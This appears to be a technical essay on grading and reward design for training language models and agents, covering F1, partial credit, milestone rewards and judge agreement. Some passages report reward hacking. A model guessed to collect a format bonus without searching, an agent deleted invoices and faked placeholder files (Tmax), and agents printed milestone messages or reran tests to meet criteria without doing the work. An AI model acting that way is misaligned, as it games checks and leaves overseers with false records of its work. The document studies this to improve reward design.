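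$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

The table shows three answers to a question with ten correct items.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct items, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| All ten, plus ten wrong ones | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One correct item, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

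Recall alone gives full marks to the second answer, although half of it is wrong, and precision alone gives full marks to an answer that lists only one safe item. In a rollout group with only the first two answers, GRPO would reinforce the first under F1 and the second under recall. Under exact match, the model would learn nothing from them.

The rules also differ in how much guessing they reward. Suppose the model is considering one more item, which has a probability p of being correct. Under recall, adding it never costs anything. Under exact match, adding it pays if p is above 50%, assuming the items are independent. For F1, take a list of s items, c of them correct, when the true set has g. Its F1 is 2c/(s + g), and adding the doubtful item changes the expected value to 2(c + p)/(s + g + 1). That is an improvement if

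$$p > \frac{c}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The threshold is 44% for the first answer in the table but only 20% for a list with an F1 of 0.4. F1 therefore encourages a weak model to guess more freely than a strong one. As a list's F1 approaches 1, the threshold rises to 50%, the same as under exact match.

F1 also needs a special rule for documents with nothing to extract, because the formula gives 0/0 for a correctly empty answer. A common convention is to score an empty answer as 1 and any other answer as 0, so F1 is also all-or-nothing on these documents.

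### How far apart the scores are

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests search agents on 200 requests for large tables. One request is for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows. The paper reports three scores: the share of tables that are completely right, F1 over rows, and F1 over single cells.

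An example from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that sells access to many developers' models, shows how the score depends on whether cells, rows or the whole table are graded. The model had to list certain clinics around Fresno, California, in a table with five columns. The correct table has six rows, or 30 cells. The model found three of the clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one, so 14 of its 15 cells and two of its three rows were correct. Its F1 was 28/45, or 0.62, over cells and 4/9, or 0.44, over rows, and the table as a whole scored 0.

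The next table shows some of the results, in percent. The last four rows come from OpenRouter's August 2026 runs, which don't include a row score.

| System | Complete tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, multi-agent (2025) | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, multi-agent (2025) | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| One person working alone (2025) | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0 | – | 84.0 |
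| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0 | – | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0 | – | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2 | – | 68.2 |

OpenRouter let the models read only excerpts from search results, so agents that can open whole pages might do better. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports an F1 of 80.3% over cells and 56.5% over rows for a system of cooperating search agents.

Most of the reference tables have hundreds or thousands of cells. If errors were independent, a person would need to get 99.8% of cells right to have a 20% chance of getting every cell right in a table of 1,000. The people in the study scored far lower on cells and still got a fifth of their tables entirely right, so their errors must have been concentrated in the other tables. This could happen if someone overlooked a whole group of rows.

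GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed about the same share of tables, but their cell scores differed by 16 points. Among the incomplete tables, the average cell score was about 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Claude Opus 5. That difference would matter to someone who planned to correct the tables by hand, but the all-or-nothing score doesn't show it. The all-or-nothing score is also noisier. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 21% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

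On shorter lists, the gap between strict and partial scores is smaller. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions whose answers are single items or sets, such as all countries that meet three conditions on population, life expectancy and vaccination. The best agent tested had an average F1 of 81.9%, and 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3% contained every correct item plus at least one wrong one, about 14% contained only some of the correct items, and 10% contained none. Recall would have counted the 10.3% as perfect. F1 is the same as exact match on single-answer questions, so the gap on lists must be wider than these averages suggest.

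Newer models have higher scores, but the choice of measure still affects their ranking. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2.6* reports an F1 of 92.5% and a strict accuracy of 83.0% on DeepSearchQA. On the same card, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.4 on F1 (81.9% to 78.6%) but loses on strict accuracy (60.2% to 63.7%). The later card for *Kimi K3* reports an F1 of 95.0%. In OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), which grades answers only as complete or not, the best result is 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with access to search excerpts only.

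### Format gates and field scores

A program that reads a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format, so trainers often make valid format a gate and score the fields behind it. Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract information from documents as JSON, a common format for structured data. The reward is 0 if the JSON is invalid or lacks a required field. Otherwise it is the average similarity between the extracted fields and the correct ones. For a field that contains a list, the similarity is a soft version of F1:

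$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \sum s_{ij}}{|P| + |G|}$$

Here P is the extracted list, G is the correct list, and the sum runs over the best pairing of their items. Each s_ij measures how close two items are in meaning, and pairs that score 0.35 or less don't count. An extracted item can therefore still earn most of the credit when its wording differs from the correct item's.

| Stage | Valid JSON | Average reward |
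|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7% | 0.232 |
| After training on examples | 79.9% | 0.507 |
| After GRPO | 89.0% | 0.573 |

The average score among valid outputs, which is the average reward divided by the share of outputs that were valid, was 0.63 before GRPO and 0.64 after it. Nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore came from producing valid outputs more often. This comparison may understate what the model learned about the fields, because the newly valid outputs could come from harder documents. The final model also beat GPT-4.1, which scored 0.457, but on the measure Godoy had trained it to maximize. Godoy didn't train a version on exact match.

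Godoy's reward gives nothing to an output that lacks a required field, so a model that can't find a value does better to invent one than to leave the field out. The reward also scores numbers by their relative difference from the correct value. If a 5% error reduces the credit by 5%, reading €1,890 as €1,980 would earn about 0.95, which is a generous score when the extracted amount will be used for a payment.

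Strict format requirements can also hide what a system can do. WideSearch gives 0 to any answer that isn't a single valid table with the right columns. Wong and colleagues had planned to test specialized "deep research" products, but these often returned long reports with several tables, so the researchers tested ordinary assistants with web access instead.

In *MedRepBench* (2025), a model reads a medical report and lists each test with its name, value, unit, normal range and whether the result is abnormal. The reward is recall alone, averaged over these five fields. Training on 800 reports raised that average by 6% over the same model before reinforcement learning. But a model can also raise recall by listing more candidates, so the gain shows that the lists became more accurate overall only if precision didn't fall.

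Exact match would probably give almost no signal for whole pages of text, since most long transcriptions contain at least one wrong character. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) instead rewards a document-reading model with the graded measures used to evaluate it, such as edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct the text. It also uses these scores to filter the training data by difficulty, dropping pages with very high or very low rewards.

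*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards more directly, using models trained to translate documents while keeping their XML markup, the tags that mark headings, links and other elements. One reward required the structure to match exactly, and another measured how similar the two structures were. Among single rewards, the exact-match reward increased exact matches the most, and the similarity reward increased them the second most. This suggests that partial credit can teach a model to get the whole structure right, but that a developer who cares only about exact matches should probably reward them directly. It is an open question whether the same is true of extraction, where the content of the fields matters more than their arrangement.

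### Partial credit for a search agent

Amazon trained its Rufus-Air model with all-or-nothing rewards for instructions, tool use and software tasks, but gave partial credit in the web-search stage. A judge compared the agent's final answer with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1, so partly correct lists and descriptions earned some reward. Chang and colleagues don't explain why they treated search differently. One plausible reason is that three correct names out of five are still useful, while a reply that breaks one instruction may have to be redone. Another is that all-or-nothing grading could waste many tool calls. An attempt can take 100 calls, so a group of 16 attempts that each missed one name could use 1,600 calls and all score zero, which would teach the model nothing.

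The reward depends on the agent's tool use as well as the judge's score. To earn a positive reward, the agent must make at least two successful tool calls, which discourages it from answering from memory. Malformed tool calls reduce the reward by up to half, and an attempt that uses up its budget without giving an answer earns −0.1. The team originally gave a bonus for putting the answer in the required format, but removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. A format gate avoids this problem because a well-formatted wrong answer still earns nothing.

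After this stage, the model scored 3.0 points higher on BrowseComp and 5.4 points higher on Seal-0, two benchmarks of hard search questions. The BrowseComp gain is weak evidence about lists, because BrowseComp questions have single answers. When a judge gives a single score, it is also unclear how many missing names count as much as one wrong name. For lists, a trainer could instead have the judge decide only which items match and calculate F1 from those decisions, as Gupta and colleagues do in their evaluation.

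### When one wrong field spoils the record

A payment instruction with a wrong account number is worse than a missing one, even if every other field is correct, because the bank may send the money to a stranger, whereas someone can add a missing payment later. Suppose a model extracts a batch of 20 payments with five fields each, and gets 19 entirely right but misreads the account number in the last. The table compares two ways of handling that last payment.

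| Rule | Includes the wrong payment | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all fields | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Exact match for the whole batch | 0 | 0 |
| F1 over complete payments | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| +1 for each right payment, −9 for each wrong one, divided by 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The mean over fields gives a higher reward for including the wrong payment than for leaving it out, because four of its five fields are right. Grading each payment as all-or-nothing and calculating F1 over payments gives a slightly higher reward for leaving it out, and the explicit penalty makes that difference large. With a penalty of c, including a payment raises the expected reward only if its chance of being completely right is above c/(1 + c), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. A developer can set the penalty according to how harmful a wrong payment is compared with a missing one.

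An error does less harm in a literature table. If a researcher collects 40 studies with their country, sample size and main result, a wrong country leaves the rest of the row usable, so F1 over cells is a reasonable reward. But a correct sample size next to the wrong study is misleading. WideSearch gives no credit for such a mismatch, because it matches rows on a key, such as the date of a concert, before it compares other cells. A row whose key matches nothing in the reference earns no credit.

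The balance between missing and extra items depends on the use as well. Someone who is screening studies for a review might prefer to delete ten irrelevant ones than to miss two that matter. A weighted version of F1 allows for this:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Recall counts more than precision when β is above 1, and less when β is below 1. At β = 2, the list of eight correct items and the list of all ten correct items plus ten wrong ones both score 0.83, and at larger values of β the longer list scores higher.

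## How should long agent tasks be graded?

A wrong field in an extracted record usually leaves the other fields intact. But an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, does its task in order, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At that error rate, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps.

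Real agents can do better than this, because an error message or a failed test often lets them notice a mistake and repair it, though some mistakes, such as canceling the wrong ticket, are permanent. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100 but repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Multiplying the step grades together would be too strict, because it would fail an agent for errors it had already fixed. Most agent benchmarks avoid this by grading the result.

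### What agent benchmarks check

SWE-bench gives an agent a real code repository and a description of a problem to fix. Hidden tests then check the agent's patch. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others pass on the original code and should keep passing. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Many runs that fail under all-or-nothing grading are near misses. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, examined 83 failed runs by the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, a benchmark of adding new features to existing repositories. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing that had worked before. In one run, the model built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but defined two functions in the wrong place. That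 mistake caused 16 of 137 tests to fail, so the share of tests passed isn't the same as the share of requirements met.

Other benchmarks grade the state the agent leaves behind. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) uses the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The agent can look things up in any order, but one wrong booking fails the whole task. If the airline's rules forbid the customer's request, the correct database may be the unchanged one, so an agent that gives up immediately would also pass.

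TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, uses the hybrid rule. Each task has checkpoints worth points. Half of the task's score is the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes everything. An agent with three of four points scores 0.375, and one with all four scores 1.

### Training on the final result

Amazon used the strictest option for two of Rufus-Air's agent stages. In the tool-use stage, the model worked in synthetic environments, each with its own database and tools. One task was to create a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. The reward was 1 if the final state met the task's success criteria and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues dropped the environments' two other rewards, one from a judge and one for format. They kept about 2,000 of 10,000 tasks, after removing those that seemed unsolvable and those the model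 always or never solved. The model's score rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench, the successor to Tau-Bench.

In the coding stage, the agent could only run shell commands, and it earned 1 if every test passed at the end. After training on about 4,000 tasks, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8%, or 11 more of the 500 issues. The finished model, after two further stages, was back at 65.6%. Chang and colleagues stopped the coding run before it converged, when they had used the available computing power. Some attempts failed because a sandbox didn't start or a connection dropped, and they removed these before calculating advantages so that the model wasn't penalized for failures it didn't cause. Neither stage included a run with partial credit, so the results show only that pass-or-fail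 grading can work for agents.

Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit equal to the share of the new requirements' tests that passed, but no credit if any existing test broke. An agent that passes 3 of 12 new tests and breaks no old ones earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests earns zero.

Kimi K2.7 Code was trained with partial credit on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. All three benchmarks count only full success, so partial credit doesn't stop a strong model from learning to finish tasks. Without an all-or-nothing run on the same tasks, though, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the tasks.

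Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, did run that kind of control. Their agent writes both a patch and a test for it. The trainer creates faulty variants of the patch and checks how many the test catches. The reward is

$$R = 3C + V + 0.4E + 0.2P$$

C is 1 if the patch passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. V is the share of faulty programs that the agent's test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches them all, minus up to 0.5 if the test gives the wrong result for the agent's own patch. E and P give small rewards for sensible edit locations and for reproducing the bug before fixing it. A wrong patch can earn at most 2.1 and a correct one earns at least 2.5, so partial credit can never make a wrong patch outscore a correct one.

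The runs started from the same 30-billion-parameter model and used the same issues and number of attempts. The table shows the share of 270 held-out SWE-bench issues solved on the first attempt.

| Training reward | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 35.2 |
| Correct patch only | 39.6 |
| Plus partial credit, for the whole response | 40.7 |
| Plus extra credit for the useful assertions in the test | 43.0 |
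| The same extra credit, assigned to random assertions | 40.0 |

Partial credit for the whole response added about one point, or three issues. Giving extra credit to the test lines that caught faulty programs added another 2.3 points, but that gain disappeared when the extra credit went to random lines. The total gain over the all-or-nothing reward is about nine issues, so it could be partly luck, but the pattern resembles the results for step-level credit in mathematics.

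Mohsin and colleagues also needed partial credit to measure progress. On DeepSWE, neither their starting model nor the version they had fine-tuned on examples solved any of the 113 tasks in eight attempts. But the fine-tuned model passed at least one required test on 21 tasks, up from 17, and the average share of required tests passed, taking the best of eight attempts, rose from 4.0% to 4.8%. Four more tasks is weak evidence of progress, but the all-or-nothing score gave none. The strict score is informative enough for a model like Kimi K2.7 Code, which solves about a third of these tasks before training.

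### Giving credit to milestones

When few attempts finish the task, partial credit for intermediate steps provides a training signal on more tasks. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which generates websites for training agents, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 tasks, with four attempts at each. With a pass-or-fail reward, the four attempts received different scores on only 174 tasks. Counting intermediate steps raised this to 767, which still left about four-fifths of the tasks without a signal.

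Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, compared the two approaches in training. Their method, BEACON, looks for visible changes of state, such as the agent picking up an object or reaching a product page. These milestones divide an attempt into segments. In a segment that reaches its milestone at step t_k, step t gets the reward

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

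where R_ms is the value of a milestone and γ is 0.95, so steps closer to the milestone earn more. The advantage of a step is then

$$A_t = A_{\text{final}} + (r_t - b_k)$$

A_final is the usual GRPO advantage computed from the final result, and b_k is the average reward per step among the attempts that reached the same milestone.

Suppose an agent picks up an apple after four steps in one attempt at a household task and after ten in another, and a milestone is worth 1. The average b_k is then 0.865. The step that picks up the apple gets +0.135 from the second term in both attempts. The first step gets −0.01 in the short attempt and −0.23 in the long one, which discourages the detour. If no attempt in the group finishes the task, A_final is zero and the model learns only from these small numbers.

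The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and on a simulated online shop (WebShop), in percent.

| Training reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Final result and milestones (BEACON) | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| BEACON, ignoring half the milestones | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| BEACON, with random steps as milestones | 74.2 | 57.6 |
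| BEACON, with γ = 1 | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Milestones only | 23.4 | 67.9 |

The advantage of milestones grew with task length. Success rose from 53.5% to 92.9% on the longest ALFWorld tasks and from 76.7% to 96.8% on the shortest. Random milestones hardly helped, so the gain depends on the milestones being meaningful.

Each figure comes from one training run and 128 test episodes, so a score near 73% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The run with γ = 1 helps check this. When γ is 1, every step toward a milestone has the same reward, so r_t − b_k is always zero and the method should reduce to ordinary GRPO. If the code matches the published formula, the 7-point difference between the γ = 1 and GRPO runs on WebShop is noise. BEACON's gains of about 19 points are too large to be noise.

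### Giving credit to turns

Finer credit can also make an agent worse. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected one batch of Qwen3-14B's attempts at retail customer-service tasks and applied a single training update under each reward. They repeated this with up to five random seeds. The table shows how fully the final database met the required conditions on held-out tasks, from 0 to 1.

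| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.522 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, applied equally to every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial credit in three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.560 |
| Partial credit, applied to turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| The same, applied to random turns | 0.513 |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model slightly worse, while partial credit improved it. The measure behind this result gives partial credit, but the model trained with partial credit also did 5.2 points better on the official pass-or-fail score. Three levels of reward worked about as well as a continuous scale. The comparison covers only one update, so it is weak evidence of how a full training run would turn out.

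Surprisingly, crediting the turns that made progress worked no better than crediting random ones, apparently because the grader measures only changes to the database. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came in a single turn, usually the last change to an order. Before that, the agent had to identify the customer, find the order and look up the product, none of which changed the database. A successful attempt needed five to eight such lookups, so giving all the credit to one turn left most of the work uncredited.

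Zhou, Jiang and colleagues then varied how widely they spread a fixed amount of credit, using another benchmark and a model from a different family. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Spreading it over the turns visible to the grader reduced the loss to 1.7 points, and including every tool call eliminated the loss. In mathematics, step-level credit had worked with a judge that could recognize progress throughout the solution, which a database check can't do.

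Modecrua and colleagues had the opposite form of the same difficulty with lookups. They first set the rewards for each turn by intuition: 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any lookup, 0.1 for any other change to the database, and small penalties for errors and repeated calls. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 airline tasks with four attempts each.

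| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Final result only, ordinary GRPO | 54.0 |
| Final result only, turn-based variant of GRPO | 68.0 |
| Turn rewards set by intuition | 54.0 |
| Turn rewards after recalibration | 69.5 |

Rewards that seemed intuitive made Modecrua and colleagues' model worse. They analyzed 5,952 attempts and found that lookups were equally common in successful and failed ones, so they reduced the reward for lookups to zero. They also began to penalize changes that weren't in the reference solution.

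A lookup that earns no reward itself can still get credit because the recalibrated method passes later rewards back to earlier turns. The reward shrinks by 10% with each turn back, so a lookup two turns before a correct cancellation gets 81% of the cancellation's reward. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found that passing credit backward did about as well as spreading it evenly.

However, the airline results are weak evidence for turn rewards. The recalibrated version beat the best final-result run by 1.5 points, or three attempts out of 200. The two runs that rewarded only the final result differed from each other by 14 points, and the better one differed from the run with intuitive turn rewards by the same amount. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the second gap to a lower learning rate.

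Coding is a simpler case because each revised program can be tested on its own. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write the next program in a saved conversation, with a reward based mainly on that program's pass rate. After four attempts, the model solved 34.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 33.1% for VeRPO and 30.5% for GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. The training data also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement.

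### Two objections to milestones

A list of milestones can restrict the agent to one approach. The recalibrated airline rewards penalize a turn in which the agent solves the customer's problem with a valid change that isn't in the reference solution. The usual remedy is to check states instead of actions. For example, BEACON's household milestones depend on whether the agent has heated an object, not on how it found the object. State checks give the agent more freedom, but they miss lookups and reasoning, which don't change the state.

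An agent may also try to produce the expected state without doing the work. *Tmax* (2026) describes one that accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process. The agent then created placeholder files with the same names and typed the results by hand. The attempt scored 0, so the check worked in this case.

The other objection is that an agent can earn rewards for milestones without ever finishing the task, as the agent on the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents such loops, but it doesn't make unfinished work valuable. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and then fails to book the replacement has reached one of two milestones and left the customer worse off.

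Keeping a reward for the final result addresses this. Without that reward, BEACON's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below the rate from training on the final result alone. On WebShop it fell only to 67.9%, probably because reaching the right pages there nearly completes the purchase. The formula's second term may explain why milestones alone are risky. It compares only attempts that reached the same milestone, so it favors short routes to a milestone whether or not they help complete the task.

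A stricter remedy is to reward intermediate work only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) uses this rule to train a model that judges long answers by searching for evidence. The model searched too much without the condition and too little when rewarded only for its final judgment. However, failed attempts get no reward, so the rule doesn't help with tasks that the model never completes.

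Who records the milestones also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit for stages such as loading data and training a model, which the agent's program reports by printing messages. A separate copy of the language model adds the code that prints them, because the agent could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the steps. When a judge grades the work, an agent may instead perform steps only to satisfy the criteria. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent can satisfy a criterion for repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test several times. The method adds automatic checks that penalize such behavior and never add reward.

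### Requirements that no test covers

An all-or-nothing reward enforces only the parts it checks. In August 2025, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Newer models may do better, but the gap comes from the grading, since a model trained only on those tests would get no reward for writing documentation.

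Adding each missing requirement to the list makes full success rarer. A trainer could instead give partial credit for documentation, style and test coverage, but only to code that passes the tests. Working code with poor documentation would then receive a higher reward than broken code, and improving the documentation would still raise the reward.

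## Do graders agree more on the parts or on the whole?

A person or a judge model has to decide whether a program's documentation is clear, because no test can measure that, and two graders may decide differently. Two graders can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy, which is how often a verdict is right. Some mistakes add no noise to training. For example, a mistake that changes every reward in a rollout group by the same amount has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

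### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can look impressive when one verdict is rare. Suppose two graders each pass five of the same 100 responses, but only two responses pass with both. The graders agree on those two and on the 92 that both fail, so their raw agreement is 94%. But graders who each picked five responses at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

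$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, kappa is 0.37. If each grader had passed half of the responses, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

All-or-nothing grading usually makes passes rare. With a long list of criteria, two graders will nearly always agree that a response isn't perfect, even if they disagree about what is wrong with it. Raw agreement can therefore be higher on the whole than on the parts, but less informative.

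Many rubric benchmarks report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" verdicts and the F1 for "not met" verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 is less sensitive to imbalance between the two verdicts. If 95% of criteria are not met, a judge that always answers "not met" is right 95% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

### How wrong verdicts change the reward

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and a judge decides each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect response earns the all-or-nothing reward with probability 0.95¹⁰, since all ten verdicts must be right. A response with one flaw earns it with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, since the judge must miss the flaw and get the other nine criteria right.

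| Response | All-or-nothing: chance of earning 1 | Mean: average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 0.95 |
| One flaw | 3% | 0.86 |
| Five flaws | under 0.0001% | 0.50 |

In every row, the mean varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

The all-or-nothing rule wrongly rejects 40% of perfect responses, but it rarely rewards a flawed one. When the judge grades one perfect response and one with a single flaw, the all-or-nothing rule scores the perfect one higher 58% of the time, scores the flawed one higher 1% of the time, and ties them otherwise. The mean scores the perfect one higher 70% of the time and the flawed one higher 7% of the time. So the all-or-nothing rule ranks the two in the wrong order less often than the mean does, but it ties them more often.

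The mean is much better than the all-or-nothing rule at separating responses with one flaw from responses with five. Their mean scores differ by 0.36 on average, about five times the standard deviation. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both responses earn 0 about 97% of the time.

### Does averaging cancel the noise?

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does if the errors are independent. If the judge's error on one criterion has variance τ², the variance of the weighted average is

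$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

With equal weights, M_eff is the number of criteria. For the five-field invoice whose total counts four times as much as each other field, it is 64/20 = 3.2 rather than 5, so unequal weights reduce the benefit of averaging. *AdvancedIF* suggests that a judge's mistakes do more harm under partial credit, which seems to conflict with the claim that noise averages out.

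Going from ten equally weighted criteria to 40 halves the standard deviation of the mean, from 0.07 to 0.034, but it also cuts the effect of one flaw to a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0225. Averaging over more criteria makes the score more stable but also makes it harder to tell a perfect response from a nearly perfect one.

The concern in *AdvancedIF* applies to groups whose responses are equally mediocre. If eight responses each have five flaws, the all-or-nothing reward is practically always 0 for all of them, so the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the mean instead, their rewards differ slightly by chance, and GRPO magnifies these differences. If all eight responses are perfect, neither rule prevents chance differences, and the all-or-nothing rule would reject about three of the responses at random.

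Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that systematic or correlated errors don't average out. As an extreme case, suppose the judge gets all ten verdicts wrong on 5% of responses and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per criterion is still 95%, but the all-or-nothing rule now accepts 95% of perfect responses and never accepts a response with exactly one flaw. The mean reward for perfect responses still averages 0.95, but its standard deviation triples to 0.22. Correlated errors can therefore make the all-or-nothing rule more accurate while making the mean reward noisier.

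Other correlated errors have different effects. If a confident tone makes the judge accept every criterion, a flawed response gets full marks under both rules. If the judge wrongly fails the same criterion for every response in a group, each response's mean score falls by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same, but every all-or-nothing reward becomes 0, even for perfect responses.

### How well people and judges grade single criteria

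Experts often disagree even about a single criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only about 0.37.

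Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. The criterion explained 15.8% and the physician only 2.4%, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main reason for disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer prompts should therefore help, but probably not much, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

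Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) compare parts and whole in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with about 13 criteria each, and had two physicians grade one response per consultation. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, slightly less than in HealthBench. Their kappa was higher, at 0.51, because met and unmet criteria were about equally common.

The two physicians' total scores for a response differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks. If the criteria had equal weights and the disagreements were independent, the expected difference would be about 0.11. The benchmark's unequal and sometimes negative weights explain part of the excess. The rest may be due to disagreements that went in the same direction within a case, in which case averaging canceled less noise than it would have if they were independent.

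All-or-nothing grading would have given much higher raw agreement here, since hardly any response would meet all 13 criteria. But if disagreements were independent across criteria, the two physicians would have agreed on all 13 verdicts for only about 3% of responses.

Hisada and colleagues also tested nine judge configurations against a final set of labels, in which they had resolved the physicians' disagreements. The best judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning, reached a macro-F1 of 0.85, and its total scores were off by 0.144 on average. All nine agreed with the final labels more than the physicians had agreed with each other (0.76). The physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the final labels, higher than any judge, but that comparison is biased in their favor because their own verdicts had gone into the labels.

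All nine judges were too strict on average, giving total scores 0.05 to 0.22 too low. GRPO would cancel some of this bias if the reward were the mean of the criteria, but under the all-or-nothing rule the bias would cause more good responses to fail. The best judge also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it graded the same responses on the same criteria again. If these changes were independent, at least one verdict would change more than half the time for a response graded on ten criteria.

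Graders can agree much more when the criteria are clearer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected criteria for research reports and for the full records of coding agents' work, then removed any that were ambiguous, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. Two groups of annotators then agreed on 90.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81.

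The judges' scores are balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports and the best scored 89.4% on coding records, about the same as human annotators (94.5% and 90.5%). The coding records were much longer, averaging about 49,000 tokens. If a judge got 89.4% of verdicts right on ten independent criteria, only about a third of perfect responses would pass all-or-nothing grading.

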